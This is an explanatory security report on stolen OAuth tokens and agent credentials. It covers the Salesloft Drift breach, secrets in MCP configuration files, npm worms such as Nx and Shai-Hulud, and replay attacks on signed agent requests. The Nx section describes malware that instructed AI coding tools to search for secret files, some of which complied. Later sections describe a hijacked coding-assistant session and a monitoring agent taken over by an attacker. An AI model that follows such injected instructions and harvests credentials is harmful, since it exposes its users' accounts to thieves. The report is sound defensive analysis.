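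In August 2025 this happened to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Cloudflare, for example, used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. Like many other customers, it had connected Drift to its Salesforce account. Companies use Salesforce to keep customer records and support tickets.

### From a code repository to 700 customers

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, described the thefts for Google, which calls the attackers UNC6395. Salesloft's *Trust Center* contains the findings of Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate. Cloudflare (2025) published a log of what the attackers did in its own Salesforce account. Together they give this timeline:

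| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 22 | The earliest activity that Mandiant traced |
| March to June | The attackers use Salesloft's account at GitHub, where it keeps its code. They download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows |
| By early August | They enter Drift's systems in Amazon's cloud and take customers' OAuth tokens |
| August 8 to 18 | They use the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
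| August 9 | They use other tokens from Drift to read email |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| August 23 | Cloudflare learns that it is affected |
| August 28 | Google reports the email theft |
| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline for eleven days |

The attackers therefore had about four and a half months between their first known activity and the first known theft from a customer.

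Salesloft did not explain in its early updates how the attackers got into the GitHub account, as CyberScoop pointed out. Mandiant added in its final summary that the attackers used personal access tokens, which let a program act as a GitHub user, to search for secrets. They also took environment variables, the settings where software often keeps its cloud keys. One of those keys may have given them access to Drift's Amazon systems, but Mandiant has not confirmed this, and the origin of the personal access tokens remains unexplained.

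Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). The number of actual victims probably lies between these figures, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and the count of 22 leaves out any victims that did not disclose the breach.

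Earlier in 2025, attackers who wanted Salesforce data had to target one company at a time. Microsoft (2026) describes callers who posed as IT support and persuaded employees to approve a malicious program disguised as a Salesforce tool. Drift's tokens let the attackers get in without having to persuade anyone.

Salesloft first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google then found that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attackers could reach only the mailboxes connected to Drift. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

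### What the attackers took

In Salesforce, the attackers counted and then copied records of customers, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. People who need technical help often paste a password or key into a support ticket, and the attackers searched the copied text for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company.

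The attackers worked carefully, according to Cloudflare's log. They logged in on the evening of August 12 and listed the kinds of records in the account. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare structured its tickets, counted its users and contacts, and checked Salesforce's request limits. After about two days of inactivity, they returned to count the tickets. On August 17 they connected from a new address, exported the text of the tickets in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs, which the deletion had not erased.

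Cloudflare then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which it replaced. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare was looking for its own secrets, so it could have missed a key for another company's service in the same tickets. It told customers to consider anything they had shared compromised.

The theft endangered people who had never used Drift, because their secrets were in the tickets of a company that did. The attackers seem to have tried such secrets quickly. On August 9, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested an API token in the name of a Cloudflare customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got the token, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer.

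### What could have revealed the impostor

The source address was the clearest sign that a connection did not really come from Drift. After the breach, Salesloft told the companies whose software connects to Drift that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a fixed set of addresses, and that they should treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. Of the 20 addresses that Google listed as used by the attackers, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and the other two belonged to cloud servers at Amazon and DigitalOcean.

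A comparison with Drift's own list would have exposed all 20. Checking only which company's network a request came from might have failed at Cloudflare, where the attackers did all their exploring from an Amazon address, because Drift itself ran in Amazon's cloud.

The attackers carelessly let one of their tools identify itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which nearly describes what they used it for. Defenders can't count on attackers making this kind of mistake.

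The queries were suspicious too, because a chat agent needs to look up visitors or record conversations but has little reason to count all of a company's users or check request limits. At Cloudflare, this behaviour began about three and a half days before the export, which would have been enough time to investigate. The volume of the export was an even stronger signal, but an alarm would have had to trigger an automatic block to stop it within three minutes.

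Microsoft, which compares the Drift thefts with two later ones, says the malicious activity often looked the same as legitimate use. It did look legitimate to security tools that check for suspicious logins, because the tokens were valid and customers had approved the program. Microsoft has since added alerts for when a connected program appears at a new address, reads a new kind of record or calls a new function. At Cloudflare, the program appeared at a new address.

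Those alerts work only for customers who have Salesforce's detailed event logs. Salesforce was better placed to notice, because it could presumably see the same few addresses connecting as Drift to one customer's account after another.

### Which single change would have stopped it

Shorter-lived access tokens would have done little to stop the attackers, who also had refresh tokens and could use them to get new access tokens. An access token valid for only a few minutes was also enough for the export at Cloudflare. Refresh tokens that expired sooner would have helped only if the attackers had lost access to Drift's systems before then, because otherwise they could have copied the replacements.

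Binding the tokens to a secret key would have helped only if Drift had stored the key where the attackers, who were already inside its cloud systems, could not copy it or sign with it.

An IP address restriction is the best candidate. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's IP addresses, it would have refused the requests from all 20 addresses on Google's list, without needing a new token format. The attackers might have been able to send their queries through Drift's own servers, but they would then have had to stay in systems where Salesloft might have caught them.

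Such restrictions cause trouble for legitimate users. Composio (2026), a company that connects AI agents to other services, introduced them after a breach of its own. It limited customers' existing keys to IP addresses they had used in the previous two weeks, and warned that a valid key would fail if the customer was on a VPN or had changed networks. Customers without fixed addresses could use a new key with no address restriction.

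Storing less data would have reduced the damage, though it would not have kept the attackers out. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce, so it considered the risk to its customers' data much lower. Sophos's Secureworks business had shut down its Drift integrations in April, four months before the thefts. Companies that needed the connection could have protected their old tickets by letting Drift create tickets but not read existing ones, if the product could have worked that way. Deleting secrets pasted into old tickets would have removed what the attackers most wanted.

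Cloudflare recommends address restrictions and narrower permissions, and it began replacing the secrets of its connected services every week. Weekly replacement mostly limits how long a stolen secret stays useful in a theft like this one, where the attackers needed less than five days from their first login to the export.

### Gainsight and the secrets that outlived the revocation

Salesloft brought Drift back on September 16, 2025, and customers were still using it in 2026. Revoking Drift's tokens had cut off the attackers' access to Salesforce but had not invalidated other secrets they had already copied.

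Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, acknowledged in early September that attackers had breached it with tokens stolen from Drift. In November 2025, attackers used Gainsight's connections to reach its customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Unit 42, the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have entered 285 more Salesforce accounts this way, using secrets from the Drift theft. Gainsight's earlier admission makes the link to Drift plausible, though extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

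The scale of the Gainsight breach is disputed. Particle.news' *Salesforce Revokes Gainsight Tokens as Breach Scope Disputed* reports that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts, while Gainsight's chief executive said only a handful of customers had confirmed data theft. As with Drift, the two figures measure different things, so both could be right.

TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025) reports that Salesforce revoked all the tokens of Gainsight's applications and removed them from its app store. Ampcus Cyber, a security company, says that Salesforce had noticed unusual requests on November 19 from addresses outside an approved list. Particle.news reports that the malicious activity had begun by November 8. If both dates are right, Salesforce noticed the impostor's requests at least eleven days after the activity began.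 A rule that refused requests from unapproved addresses would have blocked them immediately.

### Token thefts in 2026

Context.ai made an AI product for office work that users could connect to their Google accounts. Trend Micro traces the breach to malware that infected the company around February. In its *Security Update*, Context.ai says that the following month it found and stopped an intruder in its Amazon cloud systems, shut those systems down and told one affected customer. In April, it concluded from information provided by Vercel, a web hosting company, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens, which the shutdown had not revoked.

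Vercel wasn't a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for the product with a work account and, according to Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, had granted it "Allow All" permissions. The intruder used that employee's token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, and then reached project settings, which can include secrets, for some of Vercel's customers. Requiring an administrator to approve those permissions might have prevented this.

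Tokens can also accumulate at companies that supply the makers of agents, as Composio's breach in May showed. Agent makers hire Composio to handle connections to services such as GitHub and Gmail, so it stores tokens for the users of many different agents. The attacker took tokens for 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 others. Composio puts this at 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of about 1.7 million. It also revoked 5,241 of its own API keys because the attacker probably had access to a system that contained them.

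Some of the people affected may never have heard of Composio. Hyperagent reported in *Composio Security Incident* that the breach exposed the GitHub tokens of a small number of its customers, although nobody had broken into its own systems. Mintlify, which makes software for technical documentation, responded to the breach by replacing customers' credentials for its Slack agent and workflows.

Composio found that the attacker had used some employees' stolen Gmail tokens to enter internal systems that email users a login link, which anyone who can read the mailbox can follow. The Drift Email tokens could have been used the same way, though Google reported only that the attackers read mail.

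Composio revoked tokens at about 100 services, but it could not revoke every connection. Users had to revoke most API keys themselves at the services that had issued them. Composio warned that deleting a connection in its dashboard does not necessarily cancel the token.

In June, attackers stole customers' tokens from Klue, which sells information about business competitors. They used a stolen GitHub personal access token to add token-stealing code to Klue's integration service. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says that Salesforce reported suspicious activity the next day and that Klue shut off the access that morning. The response was much faster than in the Drift breach, but the attackers had already copied customer data. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports that the attackers used the data for extortion and that Klue had also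 held tokens for Slack, Zoom, Google Drive and other services.

Because the malicious code ran inside the service that used the tokens, it might have been able to use a signing key there too. Klue has since banned personal access tokens on GitHub, as Mandiant had done for Drift about nine months earlier.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a simpler failure in early 2026, when an exposed database let outsiders act as the agents on the site. Moltbook both stored the agents' credentials and relied on them to identify the agents. An outsider who posted under an agent's name would have misled readers about who was responsible for the post, even without access to accounts at other companies.

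### How far the AI mattered

The theft hardly depended on Drift being an AI agent. None of the published accounts suggests that the attackers manipulated its model. They took tokens from the systems behind it, and could have done the same with a calendar program. In April 2022, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Heroku and Travis CI, two services for software developers, and used them to download private code from dozens of organisations. Patch Day Alert's *The Vercel breach is the Heroku/Travis CI playbook* compares that theft with the one at Vercel and finds the same structure. Klue's tokens would also have been valuable if its product had not been an AI agent.

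AI does make the store more valuable. A general assistant becomes more useful as it reaches more accounts, so users have a reason to connect their email, files and code to one service and grant broad permissions. Its normal behaviour is also harder to define. A chat agent that counts a company's users is suspicious, but a general assistant might do it because somebody asked for the number. An alarm based on query patterns would therefore be less reliable for a general assistant than for Drift, while an address check would work equally well for both.

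The attacker at Composio also got in through an AI tool, taking control of an internal agent that monitored the company's systems. The attacker then used the agent to reach the automated systems that repair faulty connections, and from there ran code where Composio executes its customers' tools. Composio does not say whether the attacker manipulated the agent's model or exploited an ordinary software flaw. It believes the attacker used AI too, because many of the attempts looked machine-generated and came very quickly.

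By late 2026, thieves were also targeting credentials for AI models themselves. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, a coding-agent service, may have exposed the model keys of 1.4% of its users. Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (November 2026) describes hackers who stole AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running models on somebody else's account. The model's provider then attributes the thief's requests to the account holder and bills them for the usage.

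## Secrets taken from agent configuration files and developers' machines

A developer can run an agent on her own laptop to avoid giving her tokens to a company like Salesloft. The tokens are then stored on the laptop, and a thief who copies them can act as the agent or as the developer.

### Why an agent's machine fills up with secrets

Suppose the developer's coding assistant uses tool servers to search the web, query her company's database and manage code on GitHub. Each service requires a credential, which the assistant has to supply without asking her every time. The easiest way to do this is to store all three credentials as plain text in the assistant's MCP configuration file. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that official set-up guides often recommend this. Some guides put an API key in the command that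 starts the server, and examples for the PostgreSQL database include a full username and password.

Other secrets are in environment variables. Programs inherit these from the program that started them, so malware that starts in the developer's session gets them too. Command-line programs also save a token when she logs in, so that she doesn't have to log in each time. Her assistant can usually read all of these secrets, and so can most other programs that run under her account. The assistant has this access because it needs to read her files to be useful.

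GitGuardian analyzed data that a worm called Shai-Hulud had stolen from 6,943 machines in late 2025. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. GitGuardian says that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets. Servers that build and test software automatically made up 59% of the machines.

### Stealing an identity or stealing computing time

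| Where the secret is | What it is | What a thief can do with it | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server settings | Database login | Read or change the company's data | Identity |
| Tool server settings | Key for a web-search service | Search at the owner's expense | Paid access |
| Environment variables | Key for an AI model | Run the model at the owner's expense | Paid access |
| Saved login of a coding assistant | Token for the owner's account | Use the assistant at the owner's expense | Mostly paid access |
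| Saved GitHub login | GitHub token | Read private code and change it in the developer's name | Identity |
| Package manager settings | Publishing token | Release software in the developer's name | Identity |
| Cloud settings | Cloud key | Copy data, or start and delete servers | Both |
| Personal agent's folder | Access token and signing key | Connect to the agent, or sign messages as its owner's device | Identity |

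A thief who uses a stolen model key misleads only the model's provider, and a spending limit caps the damage. Spending limits offer no protection when a thief uses a GitHub or publishing token to mislead the developer's colleagues and everyone who installs the developer's software.

The stolen identity is usually the developer's rather than the agent's, because the agent often uses tokens that GitHub or a database issued to the developer.

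Evidence of these thefts varies in strength. It may show that somebody looked for a secret (probing), that outsiders could have read it (exposure), or that somebody took a copy (theft). Impersonation occurs only with use, when a relying party accepts the stolen credential from the thief.

### Files left on web servers

A developer who uploads a whole project folder to a website may publish the agent's settings with it. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined 14 days of logs from one small host with a few low-traffic websites and found people searching for such mistakes. He writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks across the internet.

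About 200 requests probed for AI software. Some were for the configuration files of Claude, Cursor and other coding tools, by exact name. For files that hold saved logins, the scanners checked only whether the file existed, which is quicker than downloading it when most servers won't have it. Other requests were for AI models that anyone could use without logging in. Requests from 49 addresses contained a correctly formed MCP opening message, which a real tool server would have answered. The host had none of these things, so the logs are evidence only of probing.

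This one host shows that such scanning happens, even to servers that don't run AI software. The scanners had no apparent reason to choose this host, so many others probably receive similar requests. A sample of one can't show how many do, or how often a scanner finds a key.

Santander Pelaez concludes from the 49 addresses that this was a broad scan and not one researcher, but the inference is weak because one operator can use many machines. The forged crawlers that GreyNoise described, for example, used 824 addresses and shared a single fingerprint. Some of the 49 addresses may also have belonged to researchers counting exposed tool servers, who would have sent the same opening message.

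### Keys published on GitHub

In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. These secrets were exposed, but the finding doesn't show that anyone stole them. The true number of working secrets is probably higher, because many kinds have no automatic test.

About a third of the working secrets were keys for three services that search or read the web, which would mostly have given a thief free searches. Another 14%, about 300, were logins for PostgreSQL databases, which are far more dangerous to lose.

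MCP files held less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub that year. It found 1,275,105 keys for AI services in all files, so a thief who only wants to run models has much larger supplies elsewhere. But even one leaked secret can do serious harm. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in the public workspaces of people using the personal agent OpenClaw. One exposed a healthcare company's entire internal documentation, and another gave full control of a financial start-up's server cluster.

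Coding agents can also publish secrets in the code they help write. GitGuardian says 3.2% of the public commits (saved changes to code) made with Claude Code in 2025 exposed a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The 3.2% is slightly too high for GitGuardian's own monthly figures, which peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits. By December, the Claude Code rate had fallen to about that of commits made without AI.

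Many owners never cancel a leaked key. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

### The Nx attack

A malicious package can collect secrets that nobody has exposed. Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installs a week. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, gives the project's account of the attack, and Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measures its effects:

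1. The attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automation on GitHub and stole the token that Nx used to publish packages. npm then accepted their versions as Nx's.
2. The malicious versions were available for four hours. When a developer installed one, it collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens.
3. It also looked for three AI coding tools (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and told any it found to list files that might contain secrets.
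4. It used the victim's own GitHub login to publish what it had found in a public project, where anyone could copy it.
5. On August 28, a date given in GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025), attackers began using the published tokens to make victims' private projects public. Wiz counted over 6,700 projects from at least 480 accounts.

In step 3, the malware impersonated the developer to her coding agent. The agent could not check who had written the instruction, so it treated the malware as its user.

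The AI search took files successfully in under a quarter of cases, and 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. Only about half of the victims had any of the three tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and it refused more often when the attackers described the search as an authorised security test. Almost a quarter of Gemini's searches failed because Gemini could read only certain folders by default. Today's models would probably search better, though they might also refuse more often.

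Most of the damage came from ordinary token collection. Wiz reports that over 1,700 users had secrets published and that researchers verified more than 2,000 secrets. GitGuardian counted 2,349 secrets in 1,346 public projects, according to *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack*.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes an attack on one company that began when an employee's code editor updated its Nx plugin and the malware took the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, intruders were exploring the company's GitHub projects, where they obtained a service account's credentials. The company's Amazon cloud trusted software deployments from GitHub, so the intruders were able to use that account to get temporary tokens. The deployment role could create other roles, and they used it to give themselves administrator access.

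This took less than 72 hours from the first theft. The intruders then copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal code public. At every step, GitHub and Amazon had accepted genuine credentials from the intruders. The case proves that the stolen credentials were used, although neither stolen identity belonged to an AI agent.

### Shai-Hulud and its successors

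In the Nx attack, people had to use the stolen tokens by hand. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, automatically used the tokens it stole. It logged in to npm as the developer whose machine it had infected, added malicious code to her other packages and published them. It could then steal more tokens from anyone who installed those packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports that the worm compromised over 500 packages. A second version infected almost 500 in November, according to NCSC's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency.

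Many related worms followed in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes one from February, and Unit 42 tracked those from April to June. The August figures come from TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* and The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

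| Date in 2026 | Campaign | npm packages | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | SANDWORM_MODE | At least 19 | Took keys for nine AI model providers and added hostile tool servers to assistants' settings |
| April 29 | Mini Shai-Hulud (SAP) | 4 | Took Claude and MCP configuration files |
| May 11 | Mini Shai-Hulud (TanStack) | 169 | Began without a stolen credential |
| May 19 | Mini Shai-Hulud (AntV) | 323 | Requested secrets from password managers |
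| June 1 | Miasma | At least 32 | Published through Red Hat's own build system |
| August | ChainDrop | Over 1,300 | Searched 469 places for credentials, up from 189 in earlier versions |

The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that a version of the Tensorlake package also carried the worm in October. Different people may be behind these campaigns, because somebody published the worm's source code on May 12. The package counts show how far the worms spread but not how many people lost secrets, because the four SAP packages together had about 570,000 downloads a week, while an obscure package may infect nobody.

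The attackers behind the April 29 and May 11 campaigns also impersonated an AI agent by labelling malicious code changes as Claude's work. The author's name on a commit is self-reported, like a user agent string, so they could use Claude's name without any of its credentials, although the April worm did need a victim's GitHub token to add its changes. A developer who is used to routine updates from a coding assistant may not look closely at another one.

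On July 8, npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default, which blocked the worms' usual method of infection. Yassin and Rapoport (2026) report in *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* that less than a month later, a new campaign used the configuration files of code editors and AI agents instead. Its code ran when a developer opened an infected project or started an AI session.

The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) describes the case that comes closest to the theft of an agent's identity. Mandiant found that an attacker had taken over an active coding-assistant session at an unnamed software company. The assistant recommended software the attacker had poisoned, and someone accepted the recommendation. The attacker stole GitHub OAuth tokens, spread the Shai-Hulud worm to about 100 of the company's internal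 repositories and poisoned one of its official packages, which infected a second employee.

The attacker misled the developer about who was behind the assistant's advice, and the second employee about who had made the package. Mandiant hasn't said when this happened or how the attacker took over the session, so it is hard to judge how easily someone could repeat the attack.

### Stolen OpenClaw files

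Ordinary password-stealing malware takes agents' files as well. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks such malware, reported that it had taken a victim's OpenClaw folder. Paganini (2026), in *Hackers steal OpenClaw configuration in emerging AI agent threat*, covered the discovery on February 17. The stolen files included:

- a gateway token, which can let an outsider connect to the agent if it is reachable from the internet
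- the private key with which the victim's device signs messages
- a file named "soul", which describes how the agent should behave, and its memory files, which probably record private details of the victim's life

The malware was probably a version of Vidar, a common password stealer. Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack* explains that the malware searched for files and folders with words such as "token" and "private key" in their names, rather than for OpenClaw specifically. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write dedicated tools for agents' files.

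Hudson Rock calls this "AI identity theft", but its evidence shows only that the files were stolen from one victim, not that anyone used them. The gateway token might have been useless if the agent accepted connections only from the victim's own machine. The thief may not have known what the files were for.

### Secret stores

A secret store keeps credentials encrypted and releases them on request. Examples include password managers, operating system keychains and cloud services for storing secrets. With a store, an agent's configuration file needs to contain only a reference to the key. Publishing that file would not expose the key, so a store could have prevented most of the leaks GitGuardian counted. It would probably also have protected the OpenClaw victim's token and key from malware that only copied files.

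Stores protect much less against malware that can make requests as the user. The April worm requested secrets from three cloud providers' stores, and the May 19 worm did the same with 1Password, Bitwarden and two other password managers. The Stack's *GitHub breached*, about the theft of 3,800 private projects from GitHub itself, describes malware that could read a 1Password vault if the vault's owner had left a session open. In each case, the store can't distinguish the malware from a program the owner wants to use.

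Asking the owner to approve every release would help, but an agent working overnight would have to wait until morning. GitGuardian recommends loading secrets from the store into environment variables. This keeps them out of published files, but the Nx malware searched environment variables too.

### Short-lived credentials

Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the public projects containing them. GitHub later revoked most of the tokens. If the tokens had expired after an hour, the attackers who began opening private projects two days later would have had far fewer to use.

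Attackers can still use a short-lived token if they steal it before it expires. Nx's maintainers replaced their permanent publishing token with one that npm issues to their build system for each release. TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, used a similar arrangement. In May 2026, attackers got around it by planting code that ran inside TanStack's build system during a legitimate release. Akamai and Unit 42 report that this code took the temporary token from the machine's memory and exchanged it for the right to publish. The attackers published 84 malicious releases to npm within six minutes.

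The releases also carried valid certificates of origin, which correctly identified the build system that produced the packages but couldn't show that the packages were free of malicious code.

Nx now also requires a person to approve each release. This would stop malware from publishing at a random time, but it might not have stopped the TanStack attack, because a maintainer could have approved the legitimate release without knowing about the planted code.

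Temporary tokens didn't protect the company in Google Cloud's report either, because the intruders could request new ones. A narrower deployment role, without permission to create administrators, would have been more useful because it would have limited the intruders to what a deployment could do.

Revoking a stolen token can be dangerous. The May 11 malware checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's files if it didn't. Victims therefore had to disable the malware before revoking the token. The malware might also have deleted the files if the token expired on its own.

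### Keys in hardware

A security chip can hold a secret key and sign messages without releasing the key. If OpenClaw had kept the victim's device key in such a chip, the malware could not have copied it. The gateway token would still have been at risk unless the gateway also required a signature from the chip.

Most secrets in agents' settings are bearer credentials, such as search keys and database passwords. A security chip can do little to protect these unless the service starts accepting signatures. CISA recommends that developers use phishing-resistant logins, which often rely on hardware keys, but the Shai-Hulud worm used tokens that services had issued after a login.

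Malware that stays on the machine may also be able to get signatures from the chip. Some hardware keys require a touch for each signature, which is practical for publishing a package once a week but not for an agent that makes hundreds of requests while its user is away.

### A proxy that holds the key

A credential proxy keeps the keys on a different machine from the agent. The agent sends the proxy a request without the key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. The agent never has the key, so neither malware on its machine nor a prompt injection can extract it. Mandiant similarly recommends keeping raw keys and long-lived tokens where coding extensions cannot directly reach them. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* favours a related design in which the client refers to a token held in a secure vault.

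An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy. In the hijacked coding session, a proxy would have kept its GitHub tokens from the attacker, but it might have accepted the attacker's requests as the assistant's. The proxy would have helped most if it had let the assistant change only the project it was working on, because the worm could not then have used the proxy to reach 100 projects. The company could also have cut off the session in one place, at the proxy.

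The agent also needs its own credential to identify itself to the proxy. The proxy should accept that credential only from the agent's machine, or a thief could copy it and use the proxy from elsewhere.

A proxy for the agent would have done little to protect most victims of the Nx attack, because the malware stole the developers' own GitHub logins. To benefit fully from a proxy, a developer would have to run the agent in a separate environment without her personal credentials, and install unfamiliar packages only there.

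The proxy also becomes a valuable target, as Drift was. GitGuardian found a flaw at Smithery, a company that hosts tool servers, that could have given an attacker control of more than 3,000 servers and access to thousands of customers' keys. A company that runs its own proxy has to secure it, but a break-in there would expose only that company's keys.

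## Replay, relay and stolen signing keys

A signature on a request is much better evidence of an agent's identity than a name or a bearer token, because a thief who copies the signature doesn't get the key that made it. But the thief may still be able to replay the copy, get the genuine agent to make a new signature, or obtain a key that the website accepts.

### How an agent signs a web request

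*HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines how to sign selected parts of a web request but lets its users choose which parts. Web Bot Auth specifies which parts to sign for bots and agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out its current rules.

Suppose the operator of a shopping assistant owns assistant.example, and the assistant wants to order from a shop at kettles.example:

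1. The operator creates a pair of keys in advance. It keeps the secret key and publishes the public one in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on assistant.example.
2. The assistant lists the parts of the request that it will sign. The list must include the name of the site it is contacting and the address of the key directory. The assistant may add the path to a particular page and the method, which shows whether the request reads something or submits something.
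3. It adds the time it made the signature, the time the signature expires, and a key identifier, which is a fingerprint of the public key. It may also add a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. It signs all of this with the secret key and attaches the result to the request.
5. The shop fetches the key directory, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key with that fingerprint. It then reassembles the signed text from the request it actually received and checks the signature against it.

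If the check succeeds, the shop knows that somebody who holds a key published at assistant.example signed those parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, the shop does not learn who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the order. Most web requests are unsigned, so a request without a signature could come from a person, a legitimate bot or an impostor.

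### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and an IETF working group adopted it on September 1, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). It is still a draft and may change, but companies were using it long before then. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and so does Amazon's AgentCore, a service that runs agents for other companies. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls its implementation experimental, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and reverse DNS.

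Meta seems to have started signing some of its Muse agent's requests in October. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that a DataDome researcher had seen signatures on a small number of requests from Muse and one of Meta's crawlers since about October 12. Meta had not announced the change. Signing all of Muse's visits would answer Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself, though it would also make Muse easier for Amazon to block.

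Operators such as Google and Meta still sign only part of their traffic, so a site that rejected every unsigned request in their names would turn away genuine agents. An impostor can therefore omit the signature and hope that the site falls back on the user agent string. Meunier and Major advise sites to run such requests through their existing bot checks.

Genuine signatures can also fail verification because of a formatting mismatch. Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, found that at least one major verifier accepted only an older format for the directory's address and rejected the one the draft specifies.

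### A captured signature

At noon, the assistant orders one kettle from kettles.example. The request's signature is valid for 60 seconds. It covers only a nonce and the two things the draft requires, the site's name and the directory's address. Ten seconds later, a thief gets a copy of the whole request. Encryption normally protects requests in transit, so he probably took it from the shop's logs or from a server that decrypts the shop's traffic.

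| What the thief sends | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The same order to the same shop, which doesn't check nonces | Passes | The signature hasn't expired and the signed parts are unchanged |
| The same order to the same shop, which remembers nonces | Fails | The shop has already received this nonce |
| The same order to pans.example | Fails | The second shop uses its own name when it reassembles the signed text, so the signature doesn't match |
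| An order for ten kettles to the first shop, without a nonce check | Passes | The quantity is in the request's body, which the signature doesn't cover |
| The same altered order, if the assistant had signed a digest of the body | Fails | The altered body doesn't match the signed digest |
| Any of these orders after 12:01 | Fails | The signature has expired |

A digest is a short fingerprint of a request's body, which contains whatever the sender is submitting, such as an order form. Web Bot Auth lets agents sign a digest but doesn't require it, because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body. A shop that relies on digests has to compute one from the order it received and compare it with the signed one. The IETF warns that if the shop only checks the signature, a thief can change the order and leave the old digest in place.

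The third case always fails under Web Bot Auth, because every signature covers the site's name. RFC 9421 alone doesn't require signatures to cover the name. It even allows a signature that covers no part of the request, which a thief could attach to any request to any site.

Instead of sending an order, the thief could copy the site's pages. Because the assistant signed only the site's name, he can request any page on kettles.example until the signature expires. At 50 requests a second, he could copy about 2,500 pages in the 50 seconds he has left. If the signature lasted 24 hours, the longest the draft recommends, he could copy more than four million. If the assistant had also signed the path, the copied signature would work for only one page.

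### Why few sites check nonces

According to Rijo, Cloudflare does not check for reused nonces and instead suggests that signatures expire after about a minute. Singh, who has built his own software for the protocol, found no verifier that checked for reuse. Neither account describes a recorded attack that exploited this gap.

A shop with several servers needs a shared record of used nonces, or a thief could send the same signature to two servers at once and have both accept it. The record must cover the longest signature lifetime the shop allows. A minute of nonces is easy to store, but a day's worth may not be for a company that checks signatures for millions of websites. If the record is unavailable, the shop can't tell whether a request with a valid signature is new or replayed.

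A nonce check also relies on the genuine request arriving first. If the thief can delay the assistant's order and send his copy ahead of it, the shop will accept the copy and reject the original. He gains little if the assistant has signed the whole order, since the shop still accepts only one order for one kettle.

A shop can get better evidence by replying with its own nonce and asking for a new signature that covers it. A thief who has only old signatures can't produce one. This check adds a round trip to each request, so a shop might reserve it for purchases and account changes.

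### Agent payments

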